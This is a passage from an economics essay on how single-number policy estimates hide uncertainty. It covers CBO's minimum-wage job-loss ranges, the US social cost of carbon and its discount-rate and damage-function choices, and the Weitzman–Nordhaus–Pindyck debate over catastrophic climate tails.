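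Dube's reading would also lower the upper end of the range, from 3.7 million jobs lost to about 1.7 million, if the range shrank in proportion to the central estimate. Drawing directly from the 11 studies, with CBO's multiplier, would instead widen the range, giving a 27 per cent chance that employment rises and a 45 per cent chance that at least 4.8 million jobs disappear.

### Why the headline moved

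CBO's headline estimate of jobs lost to a $15 minimum wage rose from 1.3 million in 2019 to 1.4 million in 2021 because CBO switched from using median inputs to reporting the mean of the simulation. With the 2019 method, the estimate would have fallen to 1.1 million, partly because Florida had voted to raise its own minimum wage to $15 and partly because the new bill gave employers less time to adjust.

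The mean is higher than the median because the elasticity distribution has a long tail and because slow wage growth adds more to the required raise than fast wage growth takes away. Suppose CBO expects a worker to earn $14 in 2025, so a $15 minimum requires a raise of 7.1 per cent. If wages turn out 10 per cent lower, the worker earns $12.60 and needs a raise of 19 per cent. If they turn out 10 per cent higher, the worker earns $15.40 and needs no raise. The average of 19 per cent and zero is 9.5 per cent, which is more than the 7.1 per cent needed at the expected wage. A calculation with one value for each input misses this difference, so the simulation improved the 2021 headline estimate in a way it had not in 2019.

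In 2023 CBO reduced its median short-run elasticity from −0.25 to −0.2 in response to new research, as EPI would have wanted. For a $15 minimum, however, another change in method offset nearly all of the reduction. CBO assumes that employment responds more strongly to unusually large increases, so it used to make the elasticities for teenagers and adults each 20 per cent larger for a $15 minimum. The average still came to only about −0.24, because teenagers, whose jobs are the most sensitive, make up about 17 per cent of the workers affected by a $15 minimum, compared with about a third for past increases. CBO now makes the average itself 20 per cent larger, which turns −0.2 into −0.24.

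The headline estimate nevertheless halved, from 1.4 million to 0.7 million, because wages had risen faster than CBO expected and would have several more years to grow before the new minimum took full effect. Only 8.9 million workers would earn less than $17 in 2029, compared with the 17 million who would have earned less than $15 in 2025. When CBO updated its interactive tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, in January 2024, it similarly found that later dates and faster wage growth had changed the results more than all the other revisions together. Users can choose the minimum wage and the date, but they can't change the elasticity, which is what the two sides disagree about.

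### One number or a range

CBO also estimated that the 2021 bill would add $54 billion to the federal deficit over about ten years. It had simulated a range for the effect on jobs but published none for the deficit, though it warned that a wide range of outcomes was possible.

The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of precision "incredible certitude". *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) gives the example of CBO's estimate that the health-care reforms of 2010 would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a complicated law, which nobody could predict well. Manski objected that a single figure requires assumptions too strong to be believed, and that legislators who see only that figure can't tell how uncertain it is. Manski did not accuse CBO of bias, but wanted it to publish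 ranges.

The usual reply is that legislators need one number. Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson answers, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The argument is serious, because Congress has to add up the costs of many bills and compare the total with a limit, and its budget rules would be hard to apply if every bill came with a range.

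A range also lets each side quote the end it prefers. The Washington Times (2019) reported that a $15 minimum could throw "as many as 3.7 million out of work". House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Key Findings from the CBO Report on the Raise the Wage Act* cited raises for up to 27.3 million workers. That figure includes all 10.3 million people who would already earn slightly more than $15, only some of whom would gain. After the 2021 estimate, Restaurant Business reported that both sides thought the new figures proved them right.

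The budget rules justify publishing a single number, but not withholding the range. They are also a reason to use the mean, because the mean total cost of several bills is the sum of their mean costs, which isn't generally true of medians. Job losses don't have to be added up this way, and the same 2021 analysis gave 1.0, 1.1 or 1.4 million depending on how CBO summarized it. A legislator who saw only one of these figures would not know that CBO had made a choice.

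Manski's argument also applies to the range itself. The two-thirds probability depends on how CBO pooled the studies, and someone who distrusts that judgment could instead use the lowest and highest of the 11 estimates. Without the long-run multiplier, these imply anything from a gain of 1.4 million jobs to a loss of 6.1 million. CBO considered both extremes very unlikely. This range requires fewer assumptions than CBO's, but it is much less useful to someone who has to vote.

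### What a range that touches zero can rule out

CBO's range for the $15 minimum starts at a loss of about zero, but some larger losses are more likely. The distribution implies about a one-in-six chance that employment stays the same or rises and a five-in-six chance that it falls, including a one-in-six chance that it falls by more than 3.7 million.

The range is more useful for comparing policies. CBO estimated a two-thirds chance that job losses would be between zero and 0.8 million with a $12 minimum, and between zero and 0.1 million with a $10 minimum. All three ranges include zero, but a legislator who would accept at most a million lost jobs can still use them to choose a minimum wage. The chance of exceeding that limit is less than one in six at $12 and more than one in two at $15.

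CBO estimated that if 1.3 million jobs were lost, workers who stayed employed would gain $64 billion a year and those without work would lose $20 billion, or about $15 billion per million jobs. At the upper end of the range of job losses, the lost pay would grow to about $57 billion and the gains would shrink to roughly $55 billion. Low-wage workers as a group would therefore about break even in that case and come out ahead if fewer jobs were lost, though the workers who lost their jobs would not get the raises. Consumers and business owners would pay for much of the gain.

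The range is of little help to a legislator who would accept a loss of at most 2 million jobs, because under CBO's distribution the chance of a larger loss is somewhere between one in six and one in two. If the range were narrowed to match Dube's reading, that chance would be less than one in six.

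## The US social cost of carbon: calibrated inputs, fixed choices and a disputed average

US agencies used the social cost of carbon, a price on the harm from carbon dioxide, to judge whether limits on emissions from cars, power plants and appliances were worth their cost. In setting the price, the government could take one main input from a range that an international panel of scientists had already agreed on, whereas CBO had to decide for itself how to combine conflicting studies. The central value rose from $21 per metric ton in 2010 to $190 in EPA's 2023 estimate, mostly because of changes to fixed choices, above all the discount rate.

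### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the harm that one extra ton of carbon dioxide will do. The extra ton raises the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere, which raises temperatures for centuries. Warming damages crops, health, property and ecosystems, and the analyst expresses this damage as lost consumption. Finally, the analyst discounts the losses, so that a dollar of damage counts for less the later it occurs:

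SCC = Σ (Cₜ − C′ₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where Cₜ is the world's consumption t years from now, C′ₜ is what consumption would be with the extra ton, and r is the discount rate. At 3 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5.20 today. At 2.5 per cent it counts as $8.46, and at 5 per cent as 76 cents.

To value a rule, an agency multiplies the emissions the rule prevents by the social cost of carbon. Preventing 10 million tons is worth $210 million at $21 a ton and $1.9 billion at $190. Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). At first they chose their own values, which varied widely. The fuel-economy rule for 2011 cars used $2 a ton for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide.

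### The 2010 method

A group of government departments then agreed on a common method, which the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes. The group used three integrated assessment models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, each of which joins a simple model of the climate to one of the world economy. It ran each model with five scenarios for population, income and emissions, which it extended to 2300. For each combination of model and scenario, the computer:

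1. Drew a value for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In PAGE and FUND it also drew many other inputs.
2. Calculated the damage in every year, then added some extra emissions and calculated it again.
3. Discounted the difference at 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent a year, and divided it by the extra emissions.

This produced 45 output distributions of 10,000 draws each. The group gave every model and scenario equal weight and pooled the results into one distribution of 150,000 estimates for each discount rate. The averages for emissions in 2010 were $5, $21 and $35 a ton, in 2007 dollars. The group added a fourth official value, $65, to represent worse-than-expected damage. It is the 95th percentile at the 3 per cent discount rate.

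The table averages the group's published results over the five scenarios.

| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| Average | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

The central value of $21 at 3 per cent is an average of three models. Two give almost $30 and the third, FUND, gives $6, so the result depends on how much weight FUND gets. Without FUND, the average would be $29. FUND's estimates are low, and sometimes negative, because it assumes that moderate warming helps farming and that people adapt easily. The choice of scenario mattered less, with averages at 3 per cent ranging from $17 to $28.

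Sampling error was negligible. Even if the 150,000 estimates had a standard deviation of $100, the standard error of their average would be about 26 cents.

### Fitting a distribution to the panel's range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, concluded in 2007 that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2°C and 4.5°C, with a most likely value of about 3°C. It considered a value above 1.5°C very likely and could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. The panel uses "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent and "very likely" for one above 90 per cent.

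These statements don't specify a distribution, so the working group fitted four candidates to them. Each had to have a median of 3°C, with two-thirds of its probability between 2°C and 4.5°C and none below 0°C or above 10°C.

| Shape | Chance of less than 1.5°C | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | 1.3% | 3.50°C | 7.14°C |
| Lognormal | 5.0% | 3.28°C | 5.97°C |
| Gamma | 7.0% | 3.19°C | 5.59°C |
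| Weibull | 10.2% | 3.07°C | 5.17°C |

The four shapes agree in the middle, where the panel had given numbers, and disagree in the tails. The group chose the Roe-Baker shape, named after two climate scientists, partly because it alone comes from a theory of how the climate responds. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If these feedbacks together have strength f, then

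climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f).

A feedback strength (f) of 0.5 gives a climate sensitivity of 2.4°C, 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Equal steps in f produce increasingly large steps in temperature, so a symmetric normal curve for f gives climate sensitivity a long upper tail. The group's other reason was that the 95th percentile, 7.1°C, is close to the average of 7.2°C in 21 earlier studies.

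The published percentiles imply that, before the cut-off at 10°C, f has a mean of about 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The cut-off removes about 8 per cent of that distribution, including about 2 per cent where f is 1 or more and the formula stops making sense. The group in effect spread this probability over the lower temperatures. If the cut-off were 20°C, mean climate sensitivity would be about 3.9°C instead of 3.5°C. With no upper limit, the mean would be infinite, even counting only values of f below 1.

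The group also applied the phrase "most likely value" to the median, although it strictly means the peak of the distribution. Putting the peak at 3°C would have raised the 95th percentile to 8.6°C, and putting the mean there would have lowered it to 5.6°C. How the group interpreted the phrase could therefore change the 95th percentile by 3°C, compared with 2°C for the choice among the four shapes.

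The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, thought the result still understated the uncertainty, because Roe and Baker had assumed that f follows a normal curve and nobody knows its mean or standard deviation. This seems right at the low end, where the chosen distribution gives an almost 99 per cent probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C, while the panel had claimed only more than 90 per cent. But Pindyck accepted that scientists can at least argue about climate sensitivity from evidence, which he thought they could not do for economic damage.

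### What every run held fixed

The group used three fixed discount rates instead of drawing the rate at random. It based the 3 per cent rate on the after-tax return on safe government debt and the 5 per cent rate on the after-tax return on shares. The 2.5 per cent rate allows for uncertainty about future interest rates, which lowers the effective rate over long periods. For example, if the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now is worth either $37 or 76 cents today. The average, about $19, is equivalent to discounting at a constant 1.7 per cent, well below the midpoint of 3 per cent.

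More data could not settle the choice, because it is partly ethical. Economists often break the discount rate down as

r = ρ + ηg,

where ρ is how much less people's well-being counts merely because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the climate literature the group reviewed, most values of ρ run from 0 to 3 per cent and most values of η from 0.5 to 3. With growth of 2 per cent, these give discount rates from 1 to 9 per cent, at which $100 of damage in a century is worth anything from $37 down to 2 cents. Pindyck regards ρ as a choice for policymakers, with no correct value for economists to discover.

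Reporting a separate average for each rate was therefore better than pooling them. An equal-weight average of the three would have been $20, almost the same as the central value, and would have hidden the sevenfold difference between the lowest and highest.

The damage equations are also structural assumptions, although PAGE and FUND drew some of their coefficients at random. Moyer, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Impacts on Economic Growth as Drivers of Uncertainty*, give the DICE equation as

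share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.0028388 T²),

where T is warming in °C. Nordhaus, who developed DICE, set the coefficient so that 2.5°C of warming costs about 1.8 per cent of world output, a figure from a review of published studies. The equation then supplies the damage at every other temperature. Replacing the square with a cube, and adjusting the coefficient to give the same loss at 2.5°C, changes the losses at high temperatures a great deal.

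| Warming | Loss with T² | Loss with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7% | 12% |
| 7°C | 12% | 28% |
| 10°C | 22% | 53% |

No economy has gone through such warming, so there is no data to show which column is closer. PAGE draws the exponent at random from between 1 and 3, which covers both columns, but somebody still had to choose that distribution. For small amounts of warming, FUND's central damage estimate is well below PAGE's 5th percentile, and DICE's is about equal to PAGE's 95th. PAGE's distribution was thus about as wide as the gap between those two estimates.

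The models also treated catastrophes differently. At 2.5°C of warming, DICE assumed a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and PAGE assumed almost no chance. FUND excluded catastrophes at any temperature.

### When warming slows economic growth

DICE subtracts a share of each year's output for climate damage, but lets productivity, the amount the economy produces from given labour and capital, keep growing on a preset path. In the scenario that Moyer and colleagues studied, the average person becomes 35 times as rich between 2005 and 2300 if there is no climate change, and 30 times as rich with more than 6°C of warming. When they raised the assumed loss at 2.5°C from 1.8 to 30 per cent of output, warming destroyed more than 70 per cent of output a year by 2300, but the economy still did not contract.

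They then let part of each year's damage fall on productivity. A given amount of warming still causes the same loss in a single year, but lost productivity carries over into later years. If warming costs 2 per cent of output every year and one-twentieth of this falls on productivity, then productivity loses 0.1 per cent a year. After a century it is 9.5 per cent lower than it would have been.

The table gives their estimates with climate sensitivity fixed at 3°C and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

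| Share of damage that falls on productivity | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| None, as in DICE | $34 |
| 1% | $51 |
| 5% | $110 |
| 10% | $160 |
| 25% | $250 |
| 50% | $320 |

The working group had run the same model and scenario with 10,000 random values of climate sensitivity. The average was $36 and the 95th percentile was $71. Drawing climate sensitivity at random raised the average by about $2, while moving a twentieth of the damage to productivity raised the estimate by $76. Someone who saw only the output distribution would have thought $110 extremely unlikely, because the model did not allow climate damage to reduce productivity.

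Moyer and colleagues also ran a version in which the discount rate falls as growth slows. With half the damage falling on productivity, the estimate reached $100,000 a ton. If the economy shrinks, the discount rate can turn negative, so later damage counts for more than present damage and the total depends on the year the model stops. They warned that such figures are hard to interpret and that no sensible policymaker would use one if emissions could be eliminated for $100 a ton.

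This exercise shows only how much an assumption matters, and Moyer and colleagues took no view on whether warming will slow growth. They cite some evidence that it could, from a study by Dell, Jones and Olken in which growth in poor countries fell by about 1.3 percentage points in years that were 1°C hotter. A permanently hotter climate may have a smaller effect than a single hot year because people can adapt to it, and earlier work by the same economists suggests that adaptation offsets about half the effect. Moyer and colleagues left out the possibility that disasters stimulate innovation, so their alternatives could only raise the estimate.

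### Pindyck's objection

Some modellers accept that nobody knows the right damage equation, so they propose assigning distributions to its coefficients and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this "would buy us nothing".

Pindyck argues that neither theory nor data can tell the modeller which distributions to use, and that the choice changes the answer. Pindyck had earlier fitted three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different values for preventing it. The form of the damage equation is as uncertain as its coefficients. A modeller who comes to believe that damage rises faster with temperature can replace the square with a cube and get a very different expected loss. The simulation's results then depend on arbitrary choices, but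 policymakers may mistake them for science because they come from a large computer model.

This is hard to dispute for the damage from extreme warming. Drawing coefficients for the squared equation a million times would never produce the losses of the cubed equation, and would not show which equation to believe.

The calculation as a whole does provide some information, however. In the 2010 results for PAGE at a 3 per cent discount rate, the mean was $30 and the median only $12, according to Moyer and colleagues. An analyst who reported the median would have understated the average damage by more than half. This gap is a property of PAGE and not necessarily of the climate, but anyone who accepts PAGE's equations and inputs needs to know about it, and it would be difficult to work out by hand.

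Pindyck would instead ask economists and climate scientists for plausible catastrophic losses and their rough probabilities, then calculate what it would be worth to avoid those losses. These probabilities would also be subjective, but there would be few enough for a reader to see and question each one. Pindyck did not think ignorance was a reason to delay cutting emissions, which he compared to buying insurance.

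Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues compared six models in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018). They ran each model over the same grid of values for population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. They then fitted a simple equation to each model's results, so they could draw the three inputs many times from common distributions without rerunning the full models. Uncertainty about the inputs produced more of the spread in the results than differences between the models did.

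If that holds generally, research on the inputs is worth more than Pindyck's argument implies, since there is real evidence about population, growth and climate sensitivity. However, the models have features in common, and comparing them would not reveal a mistake they share. The 2010 results for the social cost of carbon itself also suggest the opposite, since PAGE gave $30 and FUND gave $6 with the same scenarios and the same distribution for climate sensitivity.

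### Rebuilding the inputs

Updated versions of the three models had raised the official value by 2013, and by 2022 the government was using $51 a ton, in 2020 dollars. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) then rebuilt the calculation from the start in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. They replaced the five scenarios with probability distributions for population, economic growth and emissions up to 2300. For growth, they drew on a statistical model and a panel of economists, whose judgments they weighted with the classical model of expert elicitation. They used a newer climate model and new equations for farming, energy use, rising seas, and deaths from heat and cold. The discount rate started at about 2 per cent and rose and fell with economic growth in each run.

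"Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2" gave an average of $185 a ton, 3.6 times the official value, with a 90 per cent range from $44 to $413. It also gave averages for other starting discount rates.

| Near-term discount rate | Average social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| 3% | $80 |
| 2.5% | $118 |
| 2% | $185 |
| 1.5% | $308 |

The government's $51 estimate used a discount rate of 3 per cent. At about the same rate, all the new work on population, growth, climate and damage raised the estimate by $29. Lowering the rate to 2 per cent added another $105. The decades-long fall in interest rates was a good reason to use a lower discount rate, but that choice still accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase.

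The range of $44 to $413 is more credible than the spread of the 2010 estimates, because it includes uncertainty about economic growth and emissions. It still depends on what the model covers. Deaths and farming make up $174 of the $185, and the model omits losses such as damage to ecosystems. As in the 2010 models other than DICE, damage doesn't affect later growth, so the question that Moyer and colleagues raised remains unanswered even with the rebuilt inputs.

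EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) reached a similar figure. Its central value for emissions in 2020 was $190 a ton at a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, with $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. EPA averaged three sets of damage equations with equal weights, according to its code guide, *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. The 2010 group had treated its three models in much the same way. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), one expert reviewer called the report a "huge advance" and the state of the art.

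Other careful estimates are much lower. The 2023 version of DICE gives $66 a ton if current policies continue and $50 if governments cut emissions by the amount that is optimal in the model, according to *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, found that raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the result by $112 per ton of carbon. This is about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, more than the central value of 2010.

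The new work answers Pindyck's objection for population, growth and climate sensitivity, whose distributions are now based on evidence. It answers the objection only partly for damage, because the new equations use data on how heat affects deaths and harvests, but the world has not yet warmed by 4°C or 5°C, so estimates of damage at those levels of warming are still extrapolations.

### US policy in late 2026

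The federal government no longer has an official social cost of carbon. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In a White House memo of 5 May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it. He said that even if a court makes them count the emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the harm, because the uncertainties are "too great". The memo also ended the use of EPA's $190 estimate (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

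Clark expected agencies to need a dollar value in few cases or none. In any such cases, they should generally count only harm within the United States. The 2010 group had guessed that domestic harm was 7 to 23 per cent of the worldwide total, which would have reduced its $21 estimate to between $1.50 and $4.90. Counting only domestic harm is another fixed choice, and it lowers the estimate by a factor of at least four.

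EPA has since withdrawn many of the rules whose climate benefits it used to calculate. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It has also partly repealed its carbon standards for power plants, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, issued a notice on that repeal, *Environmental Protection Agency: Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. In late October the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, as Zycher (2026) noted in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*. EPA had prepared its $190 estimate for that rule.

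Climate scientists consider the first question on Clark's list, whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, to be settled. Several of the other uncertainties are real and large, including future growth, economic damage and the discount rate. But an agency that leaves climate damage out of its total is in effect estimating it as zero, which in Canova's terms is a distribution with all its probability on one number. At a 3 per cent discount rate, 14 of the 15 averages that the 2010 group calculated for its models and scenarios were above zero. To get zero or less in every scenario, an agency would have to rely on FUND alone and discount at 5 per cent.

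EPA gave a different reason for leaving climate costs out of its analysis of the vehicle repeal. It considered the extra warming from the repeal too small compared with the uncertainty in the temperature estimates, according to *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an August 2026 analysis by Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. EPA put the gain from the repeal at up to $1 trillion over 25 years. The institute calculated a loss of at least $700 billion through 2050 from repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone. Climate damage accounts for only part of the difference, because EPA also left out a vehicle's fuel savings after the first two and a half years.

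EPA confuses uncertainty about total warming with uncertainty about how much one rule changes it. Suppose the world will warm by either 2°C or 4°C, and repealing a rule adds 0.001°C. The uncertainty about warming is two thousand times as large as the effect of the repeal. Under the DICE damage equation, however, the extra warming costs a $100 trillion economy about $1.1 billion a year in the first case and $2.1 billion in the second. The cost is uncertain by a factor of two, but it isn't zero in either case. The 2010 simulations isolated the effect of extra emissions by running the model twice for every draw, with and without them, so that the uncertainty common to both runs largely cancelled out.

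## Catastrophic climate damage: when the tail decides the average

The official US distribution for climate sensitivity had a finite average only because the working group cut it off at 10°C. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the same problem could affect the whole calculation of climate damage. He proved the "dismal theorem", which states that under certain conditions the expected harm from a possible catastrophe is infinite, however much data the analyst has. An analyst can get a finite answer by cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the cut is.

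### An average that depends on the cut-off

Suppose a disaster causes a loss of x billion dollars, where x is at least 1 and has a probability density proportional to 1/x². Climate sensitivity has this kind of tail if feedback strength follows a normal curve. If the analyst ignores losses above a cap M, then

average loss = ln M / (1 − 1/M),

which grows without limit as M rises.

| Cap | Average loss | Median loss | Standard error with 10,000 draws |
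|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 2.0 | 10 |

Losses between 100 and 1,000 are ten times as large as losses between 10 and 100 but only a tenth as likely, so each range adds 2.3 to the average. Every further tenfold range adds another 2.3.

With a cap of a million, a third of the average comes from losses above 10,000, which occur about once in 10,000 draws. A simulation of 10,000 draws has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. A hundred million draws would reduce the standard error to 0.1, but the average would still depend on the analyst's choice of cap.

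Without a cap, the true average is infinite, but a simulation still produces a finite one. A typical simulation gives about 11 with 10,000 draws and 15.6 with a million. The simulated average rises by about 4.6 with every hundredfold increase in draws, so it never converges.

### From an unknown spread to an infinite average

Weitzman's model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries ahead. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is C. The model calculates how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future:

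price = β × the average of C^(−η),

where β discounts the future and η has the same meaning as in the discount rate. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to 0.1, and 10,000 times as much at 0.01.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose ln C follows a normal curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average of C^(−η) is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
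2. In practice, nobody knows s. The analyst estimates it from n observations, which Weitzman loosely interprets as the findings of n studies. Before seeing them, the analyst gives s a density proportional to s^(−k), a form that favours no particular scale.
3. The observations make a very large s unlikely but can't exclude it. Doubling an already very large s halves the density of each observation, so the probability density of s falls in proportion to s^(−(n+k)).
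4. Averaging the normal curves over all possible values of s produces a Student's t distribution for ln C. It looks almost normal in the middle but has fat tails.
5. As ln C falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The exponential eventually wins, so the average is infinite.

For example, if n + k is 20, doubling s from 50 to 100 divides the density of s by about a million. But for an outcome one standard deviation below the centre, the same doubling multiplies the value of an extra unit by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. With more data, the density falls as a higher power of s, but no finite amount of data makes it fall fast enough to offset the exponential growth in value.

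The table shows the probability density at each level of consumption multiplied by the value of an extra unit at that level. The calculation assumes that η is 2, the distributions have a scale of 1, and the Student's t has ten degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom rise with the amount of data.

| Fall in ln C below its centre | Consumption, share of central value | Normal curve | Student's t |
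|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.005% | almost 0 | 350 |

The two distributions are hard to tell apart except at consumption losses above 80 per cent, and economists have no data on what happens to the world economy after losses that large.

John Geweke had published the example with the normal curve in 2001. Weitzman extended it to almost any distribution whose scale is unknown. The theorem needs five assumptions:

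- The analyst's initial distribution for s has a fat tail. One that falls faster than any power of s would give a finite answer.
- The analyst has a finite amount of data.
- The unknown spread applies to the logarithm of consumption, so damage can push consumption as close to zero as one likes.
- An extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody learns more or changes course between the two dates.

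Strictly, the infinite quantity is the price of one guaranteed unit of future consumption. If η is above 1, the expected loss of well-being is also infinite.

Even if the first unit of consumption saved for the future is infinitely valuable, people should not necessarily give up everything to save it. If society could safely store 1 per cent of today's consumption, future consumption could not fall below 1 per cent of today's level, and with η at 2 an extra unit could never be worth more than 10,000 times its value today. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange similarly objected in 2014 that changes in saving and investment would prevent the collapse. Their objection holds only if some savings would survive the catastrophe.

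### A limit on what society would pay

Weitzman also set a minimum level of consumption, D, to represent the end of civilization. He based it on how much people will pay to reduce a risk of death. If η is 2, then D = 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the value of avoiding a certain death, as a multiple of yearly consumption. Studies of individuals suggest that λ is about 100, which makes D about 1 per cent of today's consumption.

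The price is then finite, but it grows without limit as λ grows, and nobody knows the right λ for a whole civilization. In this model, society would give up at most a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption to remove a probability p of catastrophe. The table uses p = 0.5 per cent.

| λ | Floor on consumption | Share society would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

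Weitzman gives the middle case as an example. Setting a floor on consumption makes the expected loss finite, but the answer then depends on λ, which is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe. Weitzman concluded that a credible Monte Carlo simulation would have to include losses as high as 99 per cent of consumption or higher, and that no climate model at the time did so.

### Nordhaus on the special conditions

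William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that tails can matter a great deal but thought the dismal theorem's conditions too special to justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault after considering the worst earthquake in a century. If planners consider rarer earthquakes and the best distance rises to 120 metres and then stays there, the tail matters but the problem has an answer. If the distance keeps rising, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best distance to choose. The dismal theorem is about the second kind of problem, and Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate change is of that kind.

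Nordhaus's first objection is to the utility function, which measures well-being at each level of consumption. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would destroy all consumption, even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. This is a strong objection to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad, but Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same family of utility functions in his DICE model.

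The second objection is that a fat tail does not always make the average infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^k. The density is then proportional to c^(k−1), and weighting the value of an extra unit of consumption, c^(−η), by this density gives a finite average only if η is less than k. Weitzman's result holds for any positive η because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus applies it to consumption itself, which is a much milder assumption.

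To estimate k, Nordhaus examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. He estimated k at 4.2 for all these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. He took 3 as representative and said that the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4. That threshold seems too high by one, because it is based on reading k as the exponent of the density, whereas the estimates are for the cumulative probability. The right threshold is 3, or 2.4 if the worst disasters are the best guide.

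The average is still finite when η is 2, the value Weitzman uses. But Pindyck says people's behaviour implies an η anywhere from 1.5 to at least 4, so the historical record doesn't settle the question. Also, most of these disasters were wars or commodity slumps in single countries that could trade with or receive aid from the rest of the world.

The third objection is that warming itself has a limit. In 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Attributing the whole relationship to carbon dioxide's effect on temperature gives a climate sensitivity of about 12°C. Nordhaus treated this as an upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, which makes the estimate too high. Under the DICE damage equation, 12°C of warming reduces output by 29 per cent, which leaves consumption far from zero. Weitzman had already considered such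 a limit and argued that uncertainty about welfare would remain practically unbounded, because nobody knows the damage at such temperatures.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies, got 7°C, and then allowed for carbon released by thawing soils. This adds 0.067 to f in the feedback formula and raises 7°C to 11.5°C. He rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objected that averaging percentiles exaggerates the tail when studies use independent data. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their 95th percentiles gives an error margin more than fifteen times that of the pooled data.

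In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Weitzman defended treating the studies as rival models instead of repeated measurements of one quantity. He added that even a 2 per cent chance of such warming would be disturbing.

Finally, Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's model contains no policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes make every policy look equally terrible and don't affect which one to choose. An analyst may then be able to compare two policies even if neither has a finite expected value. This argument is less helpful for climate change, because cutting emissions would reduce the chance of extreme warming. Antony Millner found in 2013 that the theorem fails once the model includes emission cuts, but his result is about Weitzman's simplified model.

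### Pindyck on bounded utility and thin tails

Robert Pindyck (2012), in *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, generalized the objection to the utility function. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has any upper limit, a thin tail can make people willing to pay more to avoid warming than a fat tail does.

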